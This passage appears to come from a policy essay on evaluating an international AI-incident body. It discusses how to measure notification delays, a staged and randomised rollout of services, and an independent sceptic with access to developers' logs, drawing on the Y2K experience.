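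The time between the start of an incident and the first notice to the affected country, which was 83 days for the Australian portal, is an obvious measure of progress but can be misleading. A developer that searches its old records more thoroughly will find older incidents, so its average delay will rise even as its behaviour improves. Grouping incidents by the month they began, rather than the month someone found them, would reduce this problem.

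Some services could also start in stages. Urgent warnings should go to every affected country at once, but training and exercises could go to half the countries that want them in the first year and the rest in the second. If the body chose the first group at random, a difference in how quickly the two groups handled incidents would be better evidence than any that survives from 1999.

Governments should appoint someone from outside the body to do the judging. They should do this at the start, and give that person access to the records and a budget the body does not control. Quiggin recommends an official sceptic, like the "devil's advocate" the Catholic Church used to appoint to argue against proposed saints. He doubts that a sceptic would have stopped the overspending on Y2K, but thinks one might have reduced it. For AI incidents, the sceptic would need access to developers' confidential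 logs, and governments would have to settle the terms of that access before an incident gave a company reason to refuse.
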